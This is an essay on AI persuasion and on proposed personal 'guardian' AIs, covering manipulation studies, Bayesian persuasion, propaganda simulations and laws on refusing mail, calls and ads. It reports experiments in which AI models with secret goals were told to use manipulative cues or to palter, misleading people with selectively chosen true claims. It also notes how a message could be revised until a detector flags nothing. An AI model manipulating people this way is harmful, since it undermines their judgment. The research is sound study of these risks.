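Google DeepMind has measured separately how often an AI uses manipulative techniques and how far it influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their opinion from 0 to 100. They then learned more in one of three ways:

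- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side using specified manipulative cues.
- Some talked to the same model with the same kind of secret goal, but without instructions to manipulate. It was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- The rest read information cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards they rated their opinion again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for the study.

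In the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying a group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The researchers had tested this judge against 5,401 human annotations. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the replying model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

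On these policy questions, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, although one used cues more than three times as often. A guardian that counted cues would have rated that version as far more dangerous, even though the two had about the same measured influence. The cues could still have had a small effect that the study didn't detect. The version instructed to manipulate did better on one measure for investments and one for supplements, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they couldn't tell whether cues were responsible.

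Individual cues gave mixed results. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered vilification, or remarks that made them doubt their surroundings, were more likely to. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. Causation could also run the other way, since the model may have produced appeals to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

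The study didn't establish what participants would have thought in semi-ideal conditions, so some who changed their minds may have moved closer to what they would have thought in such conditions. Akbulut and colleagues regard a manipulative cue as a harm even when it fails, because it is an attempt to undermine the listener's ability to deliberate. A guardian could accept this and flag the cue, but it shouldn't measure the user's danger by the number of flags.

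### Highlighting without blocking

An unreliable detector does less damage if it only comments on a message. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "rhetoric highlighting", an AI layer that runs wherever people read or write. It would underline minor problems and use different colours for different kinds of manipulation, such as loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation and misleading statistics. Readers could hover over a highlight for a one-line explanation or click for the evidence. The insulting message about cowards and the king in chapter nine would reach the reader in full, with the insult highlighted.

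Forethought imagines the system working in five steps:

1. It breaks the text into explicit and implied claims.
2. It retrieves the relevant passages of any works the text cites, along with important background.
3. It runs classifiers for the different kinds of problem.
4. It estimates how serious each possible problem is.
5. It chooses which ones to show, considering their severity, how clearly it can explain them, and whether it has already made the same point.

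The retrieval step would help with techniques that leave no trace in the wording. If an essay misrepresents a historian, the guardian could put the historian's sentence next to the claim so the reader could check the accusation. Rewriting the essay in politer language wouldn't hide the misrepresentation. The final step matters because a system that highlighted half of a parliamentary speech would give readers little idea of what deserved their attention. Even a system that highlighted very little could discredit a good argument by highlighting an appropriate emotional phrase.

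Cost is another limit. Forethought assumes that a person reads 600 sentences in an hour and that the system makes five calls to a language model per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call. Those 3 million tokens would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds at late-2025 prices, depending on the model. Few people would pay this for everything they read, but a newspaper article with thousands of readers needs checking only once.

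Writers could use the same tool to find loose reasoning or inaccurate citations before they publish. Someone who wanted to mislead could also use it to revise a message until the tool no longer highlighted anything.

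## True but one-sided persuasion by more capable AI systems

A writer who keeps revising a message until a tool highlights nothing may end up with one that contains only true statements and none of the listed techniques, yet still misleads. *One-sided persuasion* states only truths but selects those that favour one conclusion. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a certain group, implying that the group commits unusually many crimes. If each report is accurate and soberly worded, a fact-checker would pass them all, and software that looks for loaded words or name-calling would find nothing.

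People often tolerate one-sided persuasion from each other. In another of Tarsney's examples, a car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Buyers expect such omissions and allow for them. Tarsney adds that humans are roughly equal in intellect and eloquence, which limits how far they can exploit each other by subtle means. An AI that could search everything published on a subject would have far more true material to choose from, and its readers would have little experience of how it chooses.

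A guardian has to find out whether a particular selection of facts misleads. It can't object to all selection, because honest writers also leave out most of what is true. Whether a selection misleads depends partly on what the reader knows about how the persuader chose the facts.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both initially put that probability at 0.3, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone.

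The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order, and must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would convict only the 30% who are guilty. He does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction *x* of the innocent. When the result is "guilty", the judge's probability becomes

P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

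This stays at or above 0.5 as long as *x* is at most 3/7. If the prosecutor chooses 3/7, out of 100 defendants the investigation points to all 30 guilty ones and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half are innocent.

The prosecutor hasn't changed the judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty, which is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. He benefits because she convicts once her belief reaches 0.5, so he brings as many cases as possible to that point and none beyond it.

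The judge is no worse off for listening. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. After the investigation she is also right about 70, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 innocent. She is safe because she knows the procedure. If she wrongly believed that the investigation was perfect, the prosecutor could choose one that points to guilt in every case.

| Situation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
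|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect investigation | 30 | 100 |
| *x* = 3/7, and the judge knows it | 60 | 70 |
| *x* = 1, and the judge thinks the investigation is perfect | 100 | 30 |

Someone reading an AI-written message is often closer to the judge in the last row, since they don't know what the sender told the AI to achieve. Tarsney suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the prompt that produced it. Readers would then know something about the procedure, though he concedes the rule would be hard to enforce once capable models are widely available.

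### When silence gives a persuader away

In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) notes that the prosecutor would achieve the same result if he *publicly* chose how much to investigate, learned the findings in private, and then decided which verifiable facts to reveal. Knowing what he might be hiding protects the judge. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had explained why in 1981, in separate papers on sellers who can withhold information about quality but can't falsify it.

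Suppose an assessor gives every charity between one and five stars, with each rating equally common. A charity may hide its rating but can't forge one. If all of them hid their ratings, donors would expect three stars from each, so charities with four or five would gain by publishing theirs. Donors would then expect an average of two stars from the silent charities, and those with three would publish. The expectation would fall to one and a half, and those with two would publish. Only the one-star charities would stay silent, and donors would infer their rating from that. A receiver who assumes the worst about anything unsaid can therefore force full disclosure.

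The argument fails if donors don't know what a charity could have disclosed. Suppose the assessor has rated only half of 100 charities, chosen at random, and donors can't tell which. The 50 unrated charities have no rating to disclose, and their average quality is three stars. If the 20 rated charities with one or two stars also stay silent, the average quality of all 70 silent charities is (50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70, or about 2.6 stars. The 20 poor ones gain by staying silent because donors can't tell them apart from the unrated charities.

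Readers usually know much less than these donors about what a persuader has left out. Ten documents that support a claim are strong evidence if no others exist, but weak evidence if an AI picked them from a thousand, hundreds of which would support the claim even if it were false. Readers can't protect themselves by assuming the worst about every omission, because they would then have to reject honest messages too.

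### Real studies chosen by a propagandist

In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers. It emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used simulations to test whether selection could mislead people even if every study was genuine and unbiased. Their model works as follows:

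1. Scientists compare action A, which they know succeeds half the time, with action B, which succeeds slightly more often, although they don't know this.
2. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times. They share their results with some or all of the others, and everyone updates by Bayes's rule.
3. Policy-makers run no trials. They start out sceptical of B and learn from one or more of the scientists.
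4. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policy-makers only those that make A look better.

Some studies will mislead by chance, and the propagandist can use them. If B succeeds 60% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 17% of studies will record four or fewer successes and make B look worse than A. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about three such studies per round. With 100 trials per study, fewer than 2% would mislead in this way.

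In many of the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Without the propagandist, the policy-makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Policy-makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Selective sharing often worked better than funding new research and publishing only the favourable results. Weatherall and colleagues argue that outright fraud is riskier for the propagandist and often less effective. Journalists who try to be fair to both sides can have the same effect by accident, because giving each side equal space can misrepresent the evidence. Any guardian that supplies an opposing case runs the same risk.

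These policy-makers are less careful than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. Weatherall and colleagues call them rational because they apply Bayes's rule to the evidence they receive, but they treat the propagandist's studies like any others, and may count a study twice if they also hear of it from the scientist who ran it. Someone who knew how the propagandist chose the studies would learn very little from another unfavourable one. The simulations therefore show how selection can mislead people who don't allow for it. Finding out how far AI can change real people's views with facts takes experiments.

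### How AI persuades people about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for text conversations with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

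Each conversation used one of eight strategies, assigned at random. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. A guardian that looked for emotional stories and personal targeting would therefore be looking for some of the less effective methods.

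More capable models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o, so a persuasive AI doesn't have to be the largest one.

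Many of the claims were wrong. Automated checks, which agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies, but only 62% of the time when told to supply information. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

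### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

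| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Restricting the AI to human length and speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters and cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better (R² = 0.89) than the number of *accurate* claims did (0.75). Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied. Fact-checking by a guardian would help, but it would let through a large volume of true claims that all favoured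 one side.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. A decision made on the day of the conversation, such as a donation, may be harder to undo. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

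As in the Google DeepMind experiments, some participants may have moved towards the view they would have endorsed in semi-ideal conditions. The fading doesn't show whether they did, since people forget sound arguments too.

### Misleading with accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to isolating true but misleading persuasion because they studied conspiracy theories, 91% of which an automated check classed as false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In one experiment the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, and in another they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

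| Instruction | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Requiring accuracy removed more than half of the AI's power to promote the theories and had little effect on its power to debunk them. In 15% of the conversations where the researchers told it to promote a theory truthfully, it didn't argue for the theory. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues describe this as *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. The AI could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims to imply something false.

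About 6% of its claims were false, so this didn't test persuasion by true claims alone. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Accurate news stories can have a similar effect. In a 2024 study of Facebook, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, many of which were factually accurate. They estimated that these stories did more to discourage vaccination than flagged misinformation, because far more people saw them.

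An AI that has to be accurate has less evidence to cite when its conclusion is false. This protects users fairly well against flat-earth theories, but probably much less on political questions, where each side can cite many true facts. One-sided persuasion that uses only true claims may also be harder to correct. In the first of the four experiments, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. If the persuader has made no false claims, a correction has to explain what the persuader left out.

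### Facts that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

A guardian that blocked effective factual persuasion would also block conversations that help people give up false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories they already believed, for at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up, Boissin and colleagues found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect didn't depend on people deferring to AI.

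In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tested which parts of the conversation mattered by varying it in several ways for 1,290 believers. The believers' average confidence in their theory was about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
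| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more. In a second experiment, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it, by 11.8 after a single tailored message, and by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

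The debunking AI argued only one side, made many factual claims and changed minds. A guardian that blocked messages with those features would block both the debunking AI and the paltering AI. Under Tarsney's standard, the debunking AI probably passes and the paltering AI fails, since most participants in the debunking study would presumably have endorsed their lower confidence in a false theory after seeing all the evidence.

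The experiments offer two hints about how to treat them differently. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the debunking, so honest persuaders might lose little by declaring their aims, though this doesn't show that a declaration would protect anyone from a dishonest persuader. Shorter replies, which cut claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, didn't detectably weaken the debunking either, whereas restricting the political AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by about four points. A length limit might therefore hinder persuaders who rely on volume more than it hinders those who have the right piece of evidence. But the political AI lost a much larger share of its claims, and the subjects were different, so someone would have to test this directly.

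### Asking whether a belief would survive a day's research

In 2021 Owain Evans and colleagues proposed *truthfulness amplification*, which uses a truthful AI's own answers to expose subtler deception. As Tarsney recounts, they want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should be able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A user could ask an AI that meets this standard whether a day of their own research would change their view much, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. If the AI had turned someone against a vaccine with carefully chosen facts, it would have to either admit that a day's reading would probably change their mind again or say something false.

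Tarsney finds the idea useful but not sufficient, and notes that Evans and colleagues don't claim it is. People who receive advertisements and political messages often can't ask the sender anything. Others may not think of the right question. A sufficiently capable AI could also discourage questions by winning trust it doesn't deserve, or answer them in a way that misleads without being negligently false.

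A guardian would address the first two objections, because it could ask the question about every message and answer it without the sender's help. If it was independent and knew the subject well enough, it would also prevent the persuader from giving an evasive answer. But the guardian would still have to predict how one person would think, and it might not know. On a disputed political question, the result could depend on what the user reads first.

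The question also needs more precise wording. Suppose a debunking conversation lowers one person's confidence in a conspiracy theory from 80% to 66%, and a paltering AI raises another person's from 50% to 60%. If a day's research would bring both people to 20%, it would significantly change both their minds, so a truthful AI would answer yes in both cases. The guardian should also ask whether research would move the user further in the direction the message moved them, in which case they should keep reading, or back the other way, in which case they have been misled.

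## Ad blockers, do-not-call registries and the legal right to refuse messages

To test whether a day's research would reverse a message's effect, a guardian has to read the message and predict what its user would think. The tools people already use to refuse messages, such as door signs, do-not-call lists and ad blockers, do neither. They keep messages out without judging whether the content is true or manipulative. Courts have accepted most of these tools, so a defender of the devout user's request might cite them as precedents.

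### A householder's order against a mailer

In the 1960s, complaints to the US Postmaster General about sexual advertising in the post rose from 50,000 to 250,000 a year. Some advertisers were using the mailing lists of youth organisations. Congress responded in 1967 with a law that works in four steps:

1. A householder tells the Post Office that they have received an advertisement they consider sexually provocative.
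2. The Postmaster General must order the sender to stop writing to that person and delete the name from its mailing lists.
3. If the sender writes again more than 30 days later, it can defend itself at a hearing.
4. The government can then ask a court to enforce the order, and a sender who still disobeys risks punishment for contempt.

Mail-order firms challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970). Nobody reviews the householder's opinion of the advertisement, so a householder could use the law even against a fabric catalogue. The sender can dispute only whether the first item was an advertisement and whether it mailed the householder again.

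A lower court had read the order as covering only similar advertisements. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because an official would have to compare the contents of later mail with the original advertisement, which the Court thought was too much like censorship. The order therefore stops everything from that sender, including later mail that the householder might have liked.

Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that the law would keep from a recipient "ideas, information, and arguments that, ideally, he should receive and consider", but said that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on someone who does not want them.

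### A postal screen and a village permit

Five years earlier, the government itself had obstructed the mail. Under a 1962 law, customs officials examined unsealed mail from certain countries and held back whatever they judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card. If the addressee did not return it within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the item and assumed the person wanted nothing similar in future. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*.

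In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to establish definitively that listeners have free-speech rights. Lamont could have had his magazine by returning the card, but the court thought even this was too much to ask, because a schoolteacher or someone with a security clearance might be afraid to tell the government that they wanted such mail. Justice William Brennan added that people who did not want foreign propaganda could already tell the Post Office to stop delivering it.

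Under the law in *Rowan*, householders receive mail until they object to it, whereas the law in *Lamont* withheld mail until the addressee asked for it. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it would not stop a company from selling a guardian that blocks political criticism by default. But the buyer would be in much the same position as Lamont, and might hesitate to change the setting if an employer or a relative could see it.

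The 1962 law also defined propaganda very broadly, to include material meant to "in any other way influence" Americans about a foreign government's interests or policies. A request to stop anything that might change the user's mind is just as broad.

*Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002) concerned an Ohio village that required people to get a permit from the mayor before promoting a cause door to door. Jehovah's Witnesses objected, and the Supreme Court ruled that the village could not require permits for religious preaching, anonymous political speech or handing out leaflets. The village said the permits protected residents' privacy. The court replied that residents already had ample protection because they could register their homes, put up a "No Solicitation" sign and refuse to talk to visitors.

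Of the village's 278 residents, 32 had registered. The form let them admit any of 19 kinds of visitor. One resident admitted 17 and kept out only Jehovah's Witnesses and political candidates. The 17 included people from Stratton Church, so this resident's rule would fail the swap test, because it admitted visitors from the local church but not from a rival faith. The Witnesses did not challenge this part of the ordinance, and their leaders said they would respect the signs.

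In a dissent defending the permits, Chief Justice William Rehnquist quoted an earlier opinion that a man at home should be able to "shut himself up in his own ideas if he desires". But he also pointed out that canvassers without a permit could still reach people on pavements and street corners, by post and by telephone.

### The Do Not Call Registry

The law in *Rowan* makes people object to one sender at a time. In the 1990s US regulators took the same approach to telephone sales, requiring each company to keep a list of people who had asked it not to call. This worked badly, because there were too many companies to ask and many of them ignored the requests. An AI that could invent a new sender for every message would defeat such lists even more easily.

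In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission created a single national do-not-call list, to which anyone can add a personal number. Companies that make sales calls have to download the list and remove its numbers from their own. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026) explains that these companies must renew their access every year and pay for any area codes beyond the first five. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* reports 259 million active registrations on 30 September 2025.

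The registry covers only sales calls, so political campaigns, charities and people who want to argue about religion may still call. Under the original rules, a company could also call people for 18 months after they bought something from it, or for three months after they made an enquiry, unless they asked it to stop.

Telemarketers argued that the government could not restrict their calls while exempting politicians and charities. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004). American courts give commercial speech less protection than political speech. A restriction on commercial speech is lawful if it serves a substantial public interest, directly advances that interest, and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

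The judges found two such interests, privacy at home and protection from fraud. The telemarketers estimated that the average consumer had been receiving about 137 sales calls a year. People had already registered 50 million numbers, so without the list those numbers would have received some 6.85 billion calls a year. The list would clearly stop a large share of those calls, though not all. It restricted only calls to people who had said they did not want them, and companies could still write to those people or advertise.

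The exemptions did not make the registry unlawful, because Congress had evidence that sales calls caused most of the trouble. The FTC had also reasoned that callers seeking support for a cause have more to lose by annoying people than sales callers do. The judges acknowledged that an exemption can be unconstitutional if it favors one side of a public debate, which is close to the idea behind the swap test. Exempting every party's callers does not favor one side. The judges left open whether a registry that also covered political and charitable calls would be constitutional.

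### Callers who ignore the list

The registry lists numbers that companies should not call and relies on them to obey under threat of penalties, but it does not block any calls. Many companies did obey, and the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the largest direct-marketing association had told its 5,000 members not to call numbers on the list. But fraudsters are already breaking the law, so they have little reason to check the registry.

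Complaints suggest that illegal calls remain common. The FTC received 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 financial year, most of them about illegal automated calls, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). It had received about 2.1 million the year before. The FTC notes that the 2025 total was still about 48% below the 2021 total, and describes this as a fall in unwanted calls. That may be right, but people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or complaining.

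Suppose someone receives 20 sales calls a month, 4 of them from fraudsters. They join the do-not-call registry, and the 16 calls from honest companies stop. They are interrupted far less, but every remaining sales call is fraudulent, compared with a fifth before. The registry has not stopped any of the fraudulent calls. However, it has made them easier to recognise, because a sales call from an unfamiliar company is now a sign that the caller ignores the law.

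A guardian could use the same clue. If its user had publicly asked not to receive appeals for money, most honest charities would comply, so the guardian could be more suspicious of anyone who did not, without having to judge their argument. This would not work for a request to hear no criticism of the user's religion, because many honest people would think it right to ignore that request if they had evidence of wrongdoing in the church.

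### How ad blockers choose what to block

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that works from lists of filtering rules. Volunteers maintain the best-known list, EasyList. Some of its rules stop the browser from fetching anything from addresses that deliver advertisements. Others hide parts of a page that are labelled as advertising in the page's code. The list also includes exceptions for pages that these rules would otherwise break.

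These rules treat an appeal for famine relief and an advertisement for a miracle diet the same way if both come from the same advertising server, regardless of what they argue. A sponsored article that a newspaper delivers from its own server, in the same format as its news, will often get through, although readers are more likely to mistake it for journalism.

Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, started the Acceptable Ads programme in 2011. The programme lets through advertisements that meet standards for size, position and labelling, unless the user switches it off. Most participants pay nothing, but Eyeo charges large companies a share of the extra revenue they earn. Eyeo can say that paying companies must meet the same standards as everyone else. Critics reply that it blocks advertisements and then charges for unblocking them. The makers of AI guardians could be similarly tempted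 to charge for letting messages through.

Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, for unfair competition. In 2016 an appeal court in Cologne ruled that blocking ads was lawful but that taking payment to let some ads through was an unlawful, aggressive practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found both lawful in April 2018. It reasoned that readers decided for themselves whether to install the program, and that Springer could protect itself by shutting out readers who used it.

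Springer also claimed copyright infringement, arguing that the code of its web pages is a protected computer program, which an ad blocker alters without permission when it changes how the browser builds the page. A Hamburg appeal court dismissed this claim, but in July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly set that judgment aside and sent the case back because the Hamburg judges had not sufficiently established which code was protected and whether the blocker changed it. The ruling did not ban ad blockers. If Springer's argument eventually succeeded, it might also be used against a guardian that removed an insult from a web page or highlighted a misleading sentence.

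Browser makers can limit blocking too. Extensions for Google's Chrome used to be able to inspect each request as a page loaded and decide whether to stop it. Under a newer system, Manifest V3, extensions mostly have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome limits the number of rules and does the blocking itself. By 2025 Google had disabled the older extensions, including the standard version of the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin. Google said the change improved security, privacy and speed. Critics pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Ad blockers still work in Chrome, but they can't adapt as easily to new kinds of advertisement. Firefox has kept the older method.

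### Readers who take the article without the advertisements

Publishers object that a reader who blocks advertisements takes the article without paying for it. If everyone did the same, sites funded by advertising would have to close or charge readers, and those who could not afford a subscription would lose the most. This objection does not apply to the householder in *Rowan*, who took nothing from the mailer.

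Defenders of ad blocking say that opening a page is not a promise to look at its advertisements, any more than watching television is a promise to stay in the room during the breaks. They add that many advertisements track the reader or slow the page down, and a few carry malicious software. The first argument works against the charge of breaking an agreement but not against the charge of free-riding, because people can take unfair advantage of an arrangement they never agreed to. The free-riding charge is stronger against a reader who gets round a polite request to switch the blocker off than against one whose browser blocks advertisements by default.

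The dispute matters less for a guardian that screens arguments. A historian who sends someone an essay on the authorship of a sacred text usually loses no income if the recipient doesn't read it. The historian loses a chance to persuade, but nobody owes them that chance.

### Channels, categories and content

A person can refuse a channel (nobody may knock on my door), a category of sender (no sales calls) or particular content (nothing against my religion). The precedents mostly concern channels and categories of sender.

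| Measure | Who decides | What it reacts to | What stays exempt | Other routes to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the law in *Rowan* | Householder | A sender whose advertisement they found sexually provocative | All other senders | Telephone, visits, other senders' mail |
| Sign in Stratton | Resident | Uninvited visitors | Kinds of visitor the resident admits | Street, post, telephone |
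| Detention of mail in *Lamont* | Government officials | Foreign origin and political content | Sealed letters, subscriptions, mail to schools and government agencies | Returning the card, domestic publications |
| Do Not Call Registry | Telephone user, within categories set by regulators | Sales calls | Political and charitable calls, some existing business contacts | Post, advertising |
| Ad blocker | User and authors of the filter lists, within the browser's limits | Web addresses and page code | Acceptable Ads, many sponsored articles | The rest of the page, all other media |

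The boundaries are not always clear. The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that a rule separating sales calls from political calls has to consider what the caller says. The resident of Stratton who kept out Jehovah's Witnesses chose a category that, in practice, excluded one set of religious opinions.

But people who use any of these measures can still come across the same subject elsewhere. Suppose an argument could reach someone in a given year by ten routes, such as a newspaper, a leaflet, a colleague or a broadcast, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance that it reaches them by at least one route is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they close one route, the chance falls only to 87%, and if they close five, it is still 67%. A guardian that read their post, answered their telephone and filtered their screens could close all ten. It could also recognise the argument in any wording, so the historian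 could not get round it by writing a novel instead of an essay.

The precedents therefore don't show that a guardian that blocked an argument everywhere would be harmless. Courts could tolerate the blunt order in *Rowan* partly because its effects were small, since householders who lost one firm's catalogues could learn about the same goods from its competitors.

### Refusing without a good reason

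A defender of the devout user can answer that none of this affects the user's right to refuse. People may throw away every leaflet unread because they dislike the colour of the paper. If the user may close each of the ten routes without giving a reason, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to close all ten. *Mainstream* gives this reply some support, since the judges counted the companies' other ways of reaching people in the registry's favour but said this point did not decide the case.

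The reply is sound against anyone who claims a right to get the essay to the user. It doesn't cover a guardian that someone else chose for the user, and it doesn't solve the problems with old or uninformed consent. It is also weaker for children. Under the law in *Rowan*, parents could extend the order to children under 19 who lived with them. The order blocked one advertiser, but the parents in Shlegeris's congregation could use a guardian to block every critic of their faith.

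A right to refuse also doesn't determine how a good assistant should respond when its user refuses something. Patients may decline a test for any reason or none, but if the test might find a treatable cancer, the doctor should tell them so before accepting their answer. A guardian could similarly tell the devout user that the filter would stop honest historians as well as forgers, and ask whether they wanted that. If they said yes, the guardian would have no right to slip the essay in.

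## Proposals for personal AI guardians

A guardian that questioned its user's instructions in this way would need to know the user well and have their trust. In January 2026 Forethought sketched "guardian angels" that would catch decisions the user might regret. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2026) proposes a model that imitates its user, and has founded a start-up to build it. Tarsney wants "defensive systems" that add context to AI-written statements. Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT and Stanford, wants people to own agents with a legal duty to serve them. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) quotes him comparing this duty to a doctor's. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes that users keep the personal data such agents would need in a store separate from any AI.

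| Proposal | What it sees | What it may do | What it takes the user's interests to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Mail, chat, documents, phone, calendar, recent typing | Stay silent, show a cue, ask a question, warn, or alert someone the user trusts | What the user will endorse later |
| Gwern | The user's past writing and all incoming messages | Screen messages and do work as the user would | The user's own values, learned from their writing and answers |
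| Tarsney | AI-written statements, ideally with the prompts behind them | Add context and flag untrustworthy models | What the user would endorse in semi-ideal conditions |
| Pentland | The user's data, perhaps on their own phone or laptop | Advise and act within agreed limits | The user's best interests, under a legal standard of care |
| Schneier | Records of the user's life, messages and preferences | Supply data to whichever AI the user permits | Whatever the record contains after the user has corrected it |

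Most of these proposals exist only as designs. Forethought calls its sketch a rough research note. In summer 2026 Gwern was exploring a first prototype, a model trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing, but reports no results. Tarsney cites one relevant experiment, in which Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that language models could identify flaws in summaries people had written to mislead. Pentland's project has published a small test of an agent's loyalty. None of the proposals reports a trial in which a guardian protected real people from persuasion.

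### A friend's letter

Suppose the user has campaigned against nuclear power for thirty years, and a close friend sends a twelve-page letter arguing that the campaign has done harm. The letter accurately compares deaths from coal and nuclear power, leaves out the cost of recent reactors, and dwells on the friend's daughter, who has asthma and lives near a coal plant.

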